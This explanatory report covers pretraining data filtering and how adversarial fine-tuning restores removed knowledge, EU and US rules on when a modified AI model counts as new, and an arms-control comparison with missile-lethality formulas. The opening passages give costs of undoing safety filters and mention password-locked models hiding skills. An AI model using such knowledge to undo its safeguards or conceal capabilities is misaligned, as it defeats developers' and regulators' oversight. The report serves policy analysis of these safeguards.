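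They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the subject that had been removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards in other models.

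This also helps show whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one. The password-locked models described earlier often recovered a hidden skill from a single demonstration. A model that needs hundreds of millions of tokens on a subject its developer kept out of its earlier training is much more likely to be learning something new.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could also read the passage themselves, which limits how much the model adds. The models they tested were weak for their size, and the multiple-choice questions tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a project.

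O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, so the cost of reversing the filter could be anywhere between these figures or above them.

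Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied a case in which the data is easy to get. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on a public database from which they had removed viral proteins. Larger models lost more of their skill with viral proteins, but almost none of their skill with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost $47 to $79. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, this fine-tuning took less than 0.5% of the computation used in pre-training.

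A more precise filter can have a much larger effect on what a model learns. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30. These losses are the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. At the earlier example's rate of 10 points per tenfold increase, a 7,000-fold loss would lower the score by about 38 points.

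That factor doesn't measure how much fine-tuning would undo the loss. Rathi and Radford found their filter ten times more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, but that method was a weak baseline. The effect of model size on recovery is also unsettled. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover the ability to predict viral proteins, which conflicts with a finding by Rathi and Radford.

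OpenAI's attempt at filtering was less successful. It cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. One likely reason is that a model can learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it. Casper and colleagues say the success of filtering may depend on such details, which developers rarely publish in enough depth for a proper comparison.

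Researchers are also trying to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (2026) studies whether a developer can use the excluded documents during pre-training to make the model resist later fine-tuning on that subject. Other teams try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before releasing the model while keeping a complete version for trusted users.

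Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A filter on virology might therefore help, but one meant to stop rudeness or compliance with harmful requests probably won't. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need similar knowledge. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to exploit software flaws might also make it useless for finding and fixing them.

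## When the law treats an improved model as a new one

When someone downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, the law must establish whether they or the original developer, who may never see the new model, is responsible for it. A developer that upgrades its own model is clearly responsible, so the only question is how much of the risk assessment it must redo. Under the main European and Californian rules, that depends mostly on the developer's own judgement of how much the model has changed, while an outsider's responsibility depends mostly on how much computation the change took.

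### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and hacking.

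The Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, addresses this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It treats a downstream modifier (a person or firm that changes a model someone else built) as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

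Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A firm that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than 2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original computation takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about 33 times less than that threshold.

Many modifiers don't know how much computation the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a cutoff equal to a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. These cutoffs can be much lower than a third of the computation actually used. In the example, a firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations would be well under the cutoff based on the original model's computation but over the substitute one.

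The Commission uses a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. For many language models, training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training the same model on D′ further tokens takes about 6 × P × D′, so the ratio is D′/D. For ordinary training, then, a modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. Very little fine-tuning comes near that. Restoring one protein model's skill with viruses, for instance, took less than 0.5% of the original computation.

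A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data used for it. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's shorter question-and-answer page mentions only the documentation, which makes the consequences look lighter than they are.

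The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the Commission could in principle argue that a modification using much less compute had changed a model significantly. This is less likely because the Commission's question-and-answer page gives passing one third as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

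The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. This division of responsibility is coherent, but the original provider's share is difficult to carry out because nobody can yet calculate such effects in advance.

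The Commission doesn't explain how to count successive modifications by different firms. If one firm modifies a model using 20% of the original computation and another modifies the result using a further 20%, the total is 40%, but neither firm has used more than a third. It can also be unclear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer may keep control of the weights, and the Commission says this may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

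### Upgrades by the original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the developer that built the model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when its large pre-training run starts, and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), describes the original provider's further development as "never a new model". The Commission chose this broad definition because developers work in overlapping steps, such as merging sets of weights or distilling one model into another, which make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

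An upgrade sold under a new version number can therefore be the same model in law, unless the developer pre-trained a new base model for it.

A provider must still assess an upgraded model that the law treats as the same model. It must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also add the computation used for later training to the model's total. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later spends 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act now presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. An unconnected firm that did the same reinforcement learning would not have become a provider, because it would have used only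 17% of the original computation.

A provider may get an exemption for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations by persuading the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced and so doesn't carry systemic risk. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable, the provider must notify the Commission again.

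The lifecycle rule may give a more capable model longer to comply than a weaker one. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to those models throughout their lifecycle. An upgrade released in late 2026 would apparently keep the 2027 deadline if the developer built it from one of those models, while a weaker model with a new base would have to comply at once. Few leading models are likely to benefit by now, because developers also replace their bases, but the rule gives developers a reason to keep upgrading old ones.

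### What triggers an update under the Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details of reassessment. A provider can sign it to show how it meets its duties under the Act, or show this in another adequate way. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk.

The Code has two levels of testing. Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, the number of users with access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. They carry out a full assessment before a model's first release. They also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report explaining why they consider the risks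 acceptable.

They must update the report, and go through the full process again, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come true that the developer had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer.
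- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better evaluation methods.

This list covers far more than the one-third rule. It treats a better scaffold or a larger budget per answer as a possible reason for reassessment, even if the weights haven't changed. It also covers the hardest of the four events described earlier, in which someone publishes a method that improves many models at once. The developer hasn't done anything in that case, but the method may show that the developer's old tests underestimated the model.

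A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the update and the full assessment before releasing the change. If it learns of a problem some other way, it has a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as one already assessed.

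That test resembles Anthropic's comparison of an upgrade with its strongest model, but is stricter. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must not create a materially different threat, and the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Claude Opus 5, which did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some automated biology tests, would qualify in biology only if its higher scores didn't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to clear one upgrade by comparison and then use it as the baseline for the next.

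Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to draw out a model's capabilities in testing as well as the people who might misuse it could, using scaffolds, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning. Each report also describes how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. Like Anthropic's old policy, the Code includes ordinary improvements in the original assessment, so only material surprises call for another.

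The weakness is that the Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". It suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks, which is 40% of a ten-week release cycle, so a developer that releases upgrades that often has a reason to judge each change immaterial. OpenAI's two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 were 22 calendar days apart, which is less than 20 business days. Signatories may reuse earlier results that still apply, so the burden is smaller for minor changes.

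The hypothetical hacking model shows how differently the European rules treat the same gain. The table assumes that the model carries systemic risk and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Who raises the score from 40 to 65 | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The developer, by fine-tuning | Same model, but the developer must reassess it before releasing the upgrade |
| A customer, by fine-tuning through the developer's service | Depends on who controls the weights |
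| A stranger, by fine-tuning downloaded weights | No new provider, because the computation is far below a third |
| Anyone, with a better scaffold | No new provider, but the original developer may have to reassess the model once it learns of the gain |

### Changes to high-risk AI systems

The AI Act uses a different test for high-risk AI systems, which are complete products or services rather than models. They include software for hiring, education and border control. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment.

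Whether a change counts as a substantial modification doesn't depend on how much computation it uses. Suppose a company fine-tunes its software for ranking job applicants on a few hundred more applications, and the rankings become less accurate for older people. This might count as a substantial modification even if the work cost only a few dollars, because the system may no longer meet the accuracy requirement. Regular retraining on far more data need not count if the company planned and assessed those updates at the start.

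An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without retraining the model, because the chatbot's purpose has changed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended under the draft.

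This test catches changes that use too little compute to trigger the one-third rule. It works for a hiring system because the system has a stated purpose and a list of requirements to check it against. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose and might get better at hacking without breaching any written requirement. Approving planned changes in advance carries over more easily. The Code has a similar provision, under which developers list the conditions that would invalidate their reasoning.

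Modifying an older system can also bring it under the rules. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in certain products. Mondaq reports that systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. By contrast, an old general-purpose model apparently keeps its extra time to comply even after an upgrade.

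### California and New York

California's legislature first tried to hold developers responsible for other people's changes to their models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill aimed to prevent serious harm from advanced models "and their derivatives", in the words of Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an early version in which a new state office would have overseen developers' risk assessments.

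Under the final bill, a firm that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the resulting model. Below that threshold, the fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing serious harm. Someone would therefore always have been responsible for a cheap but dangerous modification, which the one-third rule does not ensure. But developers of open-weight models might have had no reliable way to comply except to withhold the weights.

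SB 53, which California enacted a year later, dropped that approach. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, though neither stage would be enough alone.

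The law is less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. Its duties fall on a frontier developer, a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. If this means the person's own computation, a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model isn't covered. And if one company spent 9 × 10^25 operations on a model and an unconnected company added 2 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. A court might read the definition more broadly to avoid this.

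SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model qualifies. This makes a company's own rule enforceable. The rule doesn't have to contain a number, however, so a phrase as loose as Anthropic's "significantly more capable" might be enough.

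SB 53 is firmer about the baseline for comparison. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than in an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss an upgrade's risk just by showing that a rival's model already gives the same information.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss distilled models, because training a small model on a stronger model's answers can take far fewer. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation used more than $5 million of computation, however few operations it took. The governor later signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, so the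 June text shows how a law can cover distillation but may not match what New York now requires.

### The case for and against computation

The main objection to these thresholds is that computation is a poor measure of how much a modification improves a model. The survey by Davidson and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can bring large gains with less than 1% of the original training computation. Better prompts and scaffolds, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, use no training computation.

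The threshold can even rank modifications in the wrong order. In the earlier example, where models' scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, increasing ordinary training computation by a third adds 10 × log₁₀(4/3), or about 1.2 points. A modifier who did this would be at the threshold for becoming a provider, while the person who raised the hacking model's score by 25 points with a few thousand examples would be far below it.

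Another gap involves distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The European Commission generally counts the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but it doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher. A small model can therefore acquire abilities from a teacher that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train while its own total stays below 10^25.

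Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

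Defenders of the thresholds don't claim that computation measures danger accurately. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and uses it because many firms need a simple way to tell whether the law applies to them. Developers plan their computation before a large training run, so they can notify regulators before the model exists and its abilities can be tested. If the rule relied on capability tests, a modifier could avoid the duties of a provider by running poor tests.

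Computation is also somewhat hard to check. The Commission accepts estimates within roughly 30% of the true figure. If the original developer reports 6 × 10^25 operations, the real number could be between about 4.2 and 7.8 × 10^25, which puts the one-third threshold between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^25. This uncertainty matters only for very large modifications, since fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original computation is below the threshold on any estimate.

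The Commission also argues that a modifier who passes the one-third threshold has probably used a great deal of new training data, which the copyright policy and data summary are meant to cover. The threshold suits these duties well because it is close to a comparison of data quantities. It is much less suited to the duties about systemic risk, because a small set of examples chosen for their danger can affect risk more than trillions of ordinary tokens.

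Computation is therefore more defensible for deciding who has to report to a regulator than for deciding whether a model's risk has changed. European law largely respects this difference for the original developer, because the Code's triggers concern the model's abilities and use. The objection to relying on computation is strongest for downstream modifiers, because computation alone normally determines whether the law treats their model as new. But lowering the threshold would mostly burden honest firms, since a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model to attack someone is unlikely to send the Commission a risk assessment, whatever the threshold.

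### Enforcement since August 2026 and possible replacements

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.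 The answers about monitoring could show whether developers reassess models that have changed since release, but neither set concerns who becomes the provider of a modified model.

The Commission is also drafting rules on how long it has to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years. A developer that upgrades a model every few weeks will have changed it many times in that period, so an investigation may depend on how well the developer recorded what each version could do.

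The one-third rule may not last. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it intends for a future when modifiers may use much more computation. It says it will keep looking for other measures of generality and capability, especially ones that smaller firms could easily use, and may consider benchmarks. It can also change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks to it. The behavioural comparisons that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed are the most developed alternative for modified models, but regulators would first have to set a threshold for them.

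California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour a definition based on computation over one based on capability tests.

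## How arms control decides when an upgraded weapon is a new weapon

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear missiles in the 1970s, they also needed a definition of a new missile that outsiders could check. They based it on size, weight and construction, although the danger a missile posed depended heavily on its accuracy.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability exists when no rival has a strong incentive to strike first during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to build more or better weapons (arms-race stability).

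Missile silos are underground concrete structures that protect missiles from nearby nuclear explosions. If two rivals have weapons that can destroy each other's silos, whoever fires first may remove much of the other's ability to retaliate. A side that fears such an attack has a reason to launch before it loses its missiles. Hafemeister's *Science and society test VIII* describes this as pressure for a "now or never" launch on warning. The threatened side may also build more missiles or stronger silos, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

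In *The Trident II Missile*, Norris explains that people traditionally saw missile submarines as "good" nuclear weapons because an enemy couldn't find and destroy them, and their missiles weren't accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Norris, writing before Congress had agreed to buy Trident II, warned that the new missile would be accurate enough to threaten those silos.

### Accuracy, yield and numbers

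Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle within which half its warheads would land. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is approximately

P = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

where R is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. If R equals the CEP, the chance is 50%. The formula assumes that the warhead works and that misses scatter evenly around the target.

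A more powerful explosion increases R surprisingly little. Hafemeister shows that the pressure close to a nuclear explosion is proportional to the yield (its explosive energy) divided by the cube of the distance. Producing the same pressure twice as far away therefore takes eight times the yield, so R grows with the cube root of the yield. The term (R / CEP)² in the formula is then proportional to the weapon's lethality:

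lethality = yield^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the miss distance multiplies lethality by 2², or 4. Raising the yield eightfold multiplies it by 8^(2/3), which is also 4.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) estimates that a Soviet warhead of about 550 kilotons with a CEP of 250 metres had a 63% chance of destroying an American silo, and that two such warheads had an 86% chance. With a lethal radius of 300 metres, the formula gives the same results and can be used for other cases.

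| Attack on one silo | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|
| One warhead | 63% |
| One warhead with twice the yield | 79% |
| Two warheads | 86% |
| Four warheads | 98% |
| One warhead with eight times the yield | 98% |
| One warhead with half the miss distance | 98% |

Better guidance can therefore add as much lethality as quadrupling the number of warheads. It can also make a warhead more lethal even as its explosive power falls, so measuring explosive power alone can miss the improvement. Hafemeister reports that American missiles became about 20 times more accurate between 1954 and 1970, while the yield of their warheads fell by a factor of about 100. By the lethality formula, each warhead became about 19 times more lethal against a silo (20² / 100^(2/3)).

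The defender can respond by strengthening the silos. Leitenberg, in a paper on American and Soviet forces, notes that a missile of moderate accuracy may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch (psi) but probably not one built for 2,000. Strengthening the silo this much cuts the warhead's lethal radius by a factor of about 1.9, which protects the silo as much as nearly doubling the missile's miss distance would.

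Putting several warheads on each missile makes striking first more attractive. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), can each hit a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and two warheads aimed at the same silo have an 86% chance of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 100 and destroy about 43 missiles, which leaves the attacker with none and the victim with 57. If every missile carries ten, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo. This destroys about 86 missiles and leaves the attacker with 80 and the victim with 14.

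Bunn and Tsipis warned that such calculations exaggerate what an attacker could count on. If only 75% of missiles work, the chance that two warheads destroy a silo falls from 86% to 72%. Some errors, such as those caused by unexpected wind over a missile field, affect many warheads at once and don't average out. Early explosions can also destroy warheads that arrive later. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders couldn't be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of America's land-based missiles, which were only a quarter of its strategic forces.

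This is a good reason to doubt that either side would have launched a surprise attack in peacetime. It is less reassuring about a crisis, because the defender's planners tend to assume that the enemy's weapons will work well. The figures also date from 1983, and the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* argues that large improvements in accuracy and remote sensing have since made nuclear arsenals more vulnerable.

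### What counted as a new missile

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) allowed each side a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and bomber-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from 1981. It permitted modernisation unless another clause forbade it. One such clause limited each side to testing and deploying one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range over 5,500 kilometres, and required that type to be light.

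The agreed interpretations in *SALT II Text* (1979) compare a missile with the ICBMs flown by 1 May 1979. It counted as a new type if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant in any stage, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.

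| Change to an existing ICBM | New type? |
|---|---|
| 4% longer | No |
| 6% longer | Yes |
| An extra stage | Yes |
| Solid instead of liquid fuel in one stage | Yes |
| 10% lighter, because it carries fewer warheads | No |
| Guidance that halves the miss distance | No |

The fixed date kept small changes from adding up to a large one. Two successive 4% increases in length would make a missile about 8.2% longer than the 1979 version, so it would count as new. A similar rule applied to the one new missile that was permitted. Engineers could adjust it during early tests, but after its 25th launch, or its last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its dimensions and weights had to stay within 5% of their values at that point. Each side could also increase a silo's internal volume by at most 32% of the original, so a silo of unchanged depth could become about 15% wider.

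Physical features suited the treaty because each side had to check the other from a distance, with satellites and other "national technical means". Hafemeister estimates that a satellite camera 150 kilometres up could pick out an object about 15 centimetres across, before allowing for blur from the optics and the atmosphere. A 5% change in the length of a 20-metre missile is one metre. A missile's accuracy depends on gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer model of the earth's gravity, which satellites cannot photograph. Outsiders can learn something about accuracy by watching flight tests, but even the missile's owner needs many tests to measure it well.

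The treaty's definition therefore left out the kind of upgrade that most alarmed American planners. In autumn 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and Bunn and Tsipis trace the American fear of a "window of vulnerability" to those tests.

For bombers, SALT II used ability as a test. A future aircraft would count as a heavy bomber if it could do the job at least as well as the types already listed, and a joint commission would settle cases one by one. An aircraft would not count if visible differences showed that it couldn't do the job. The Soviet Union, for example, had to add such differences to 31 tankers built on a bomber design within six months of the treaty taking effect. This test was closer to what mattered, but it required the United States and the Soviet Union to keep agreeing.

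The treaty never took effect. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, and the Senate never approved it. It would have expired in 1985.

New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, also defined a new type of missile by physical features, including its stages, propellant, length and diameter. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the US Department of Defense. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the two countries extended it to 5 February 2026. Russia then suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty could be extended by at most five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), so it has now expired.

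### The fuze on the W76-1 warhead

The W76, carried on submarines by Trident II missiles, is the most numerous warhead in the US arsenal. In 2009 the Navy began receiving a refurbished version, the W76-1, under a programme to extend the warhead's life by decades. The programme also replaced the fuze, which controls when the warhead explodes. In *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argued that the new fuze roughly tripled the killing power of the existing missile force.

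The old fuze exploded the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead on course to land too far away flew over the silo and exploded beyond it. But an explosion above a silo can also destroy it, if it happens within a dome-shaped space over the target. The new fuze uses that space in three steps:

1. It measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed the warhead much.
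2. It compares the result with the altitude expected on the planned path. A warhead that is too high will land too far away, and one that is too low will fall short.
3. It adjusts the height of the explosion so that as many warheads as possible explode inside the dome.

Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo, so that more warheads pass over it. The Defense Post's *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability* (2023) similarly explains that errors along the flight path are normally larger than sideways errors, and that the fuze makes the two effectively equal.

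Kristensen and colleagues put Trident II's CEP at about 100 metres, roughly the same as the W76's lethal radius against a silo hardened to 10,000 psi. About half the warheads with the old fuze would therefore destroy such a silo, compared with 86% with the new one. Three old warheads would do about as well as one new one (1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%), which explains the factor of three. By the lethality formula, matching the new fuze with the old one would take either a CEP of about 59 metres or a yield of about 480 kilotons instead of 100, slightly more than the 455 kilotons of the Navy's much larger W88 warhead. The improvement is smaller against targets hardened to only 2,000 psi, where the chance of destroying the target rises from 83% to 99%.

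They calculated that 272 of the 506 W76-1 warheads then on submarines could destroy essentially all of Russia's 136 missile silos by aiming two at each. If each warhead had an 86% chance of destroying its silo, two or three silos would survive. If one warhead in ten also failed to work, about seven would survive, and their missiles could each carry several warheads.

Kristensen and colleagues worried mainly about crisis stability. Russia had no working satellite system to detect launches and might have had 15 minutes' warning or less. Fear of losing its silos could push it to keep its missiles at higher readiness or let lower-level commanders launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely.

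Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees US warhead production, says the refurbishment "does not provide new military capabilities". US policy had ruled out new capabilities since 2010. But the article also cites Pentagon budget documents that describe the fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". Britain uses the same fuze, and its defence secretary, Des Browne, called the replacement "not an upgrading of the system". The Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* contrasts Browne's claim with a statement by Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the US Navy's missile programme in the 1990s, that the Navy would get a significant improvement "just by changing the fuse".

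In Defense One's *Let's Correct a Misperception About Nuclear Modernization* (2022), two members of Congress, Jim Cooper and Doug Lamborn, disputed a *Washington Post* article's claim that new fuzes would "roughly double" the arsenal's ability to destroy hard targets. They reported the Pentagon's answer that the fuzes affect reliability far more than performance. They added that actually doubling American nuclear capability would take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

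They are right that the fuze doesn't increase the yield, but the argument for a large gain is about where the warhead explodes, and they don't give their own estimate of how often it would destroy a silo. Their point about cost is also weak, because a cheap part can make a large difference if it corrects a common cause of misses. The Navy's own statements are good evidence that it wanted this improvement, but the size of the gain is less certain. In a later article for Responsible Statecraft, Postol used the phrase "more than doubles" instead of giving a factor of three.

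The two sides may also mean different things by "capability". Kristensen and colleagues concede that Russian officials already had to expect American land-based missiles to destroy their silos. The fuze may therefore have added little if a new capability means being able to destroy a kind of target that the arsenal couldn't destroy before, but the change was large if it means what each warhead can do. In *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen estimates that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets rose from about 20% to 100% in a decade. That also freed the larger W88 warheads for other targets, such as deeply buried command posts.

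Kristensen and colleagues say the Navy wanted a better fuze for Trident II partly because the START II treaty would have retired the MX Peacekeeper, the Air Force's best missile for destroying silos. A 1994 government study had found that fewer warheads with better fuzes could cover the same targets. The new fuze didn't make Trident II a new type of missile because it didn't change the missile's stages, propellant or dimensions.

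### Counting warheads in reserve

A country can also increase its striking power without improving any weapon by "uploading", which means loading stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that each Trident II carried four or five warheads on average and could carry eight. According to Kristensen (2023), half of America's 400 Minuteman III missiles can carry up to three warheads and the other half carry one, with 800 warheads available for them. The earlier analysis counted about 400 on the missiles. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) estimates the US stockpile at 3,708 warheads, of which about 1,770 were deployed.

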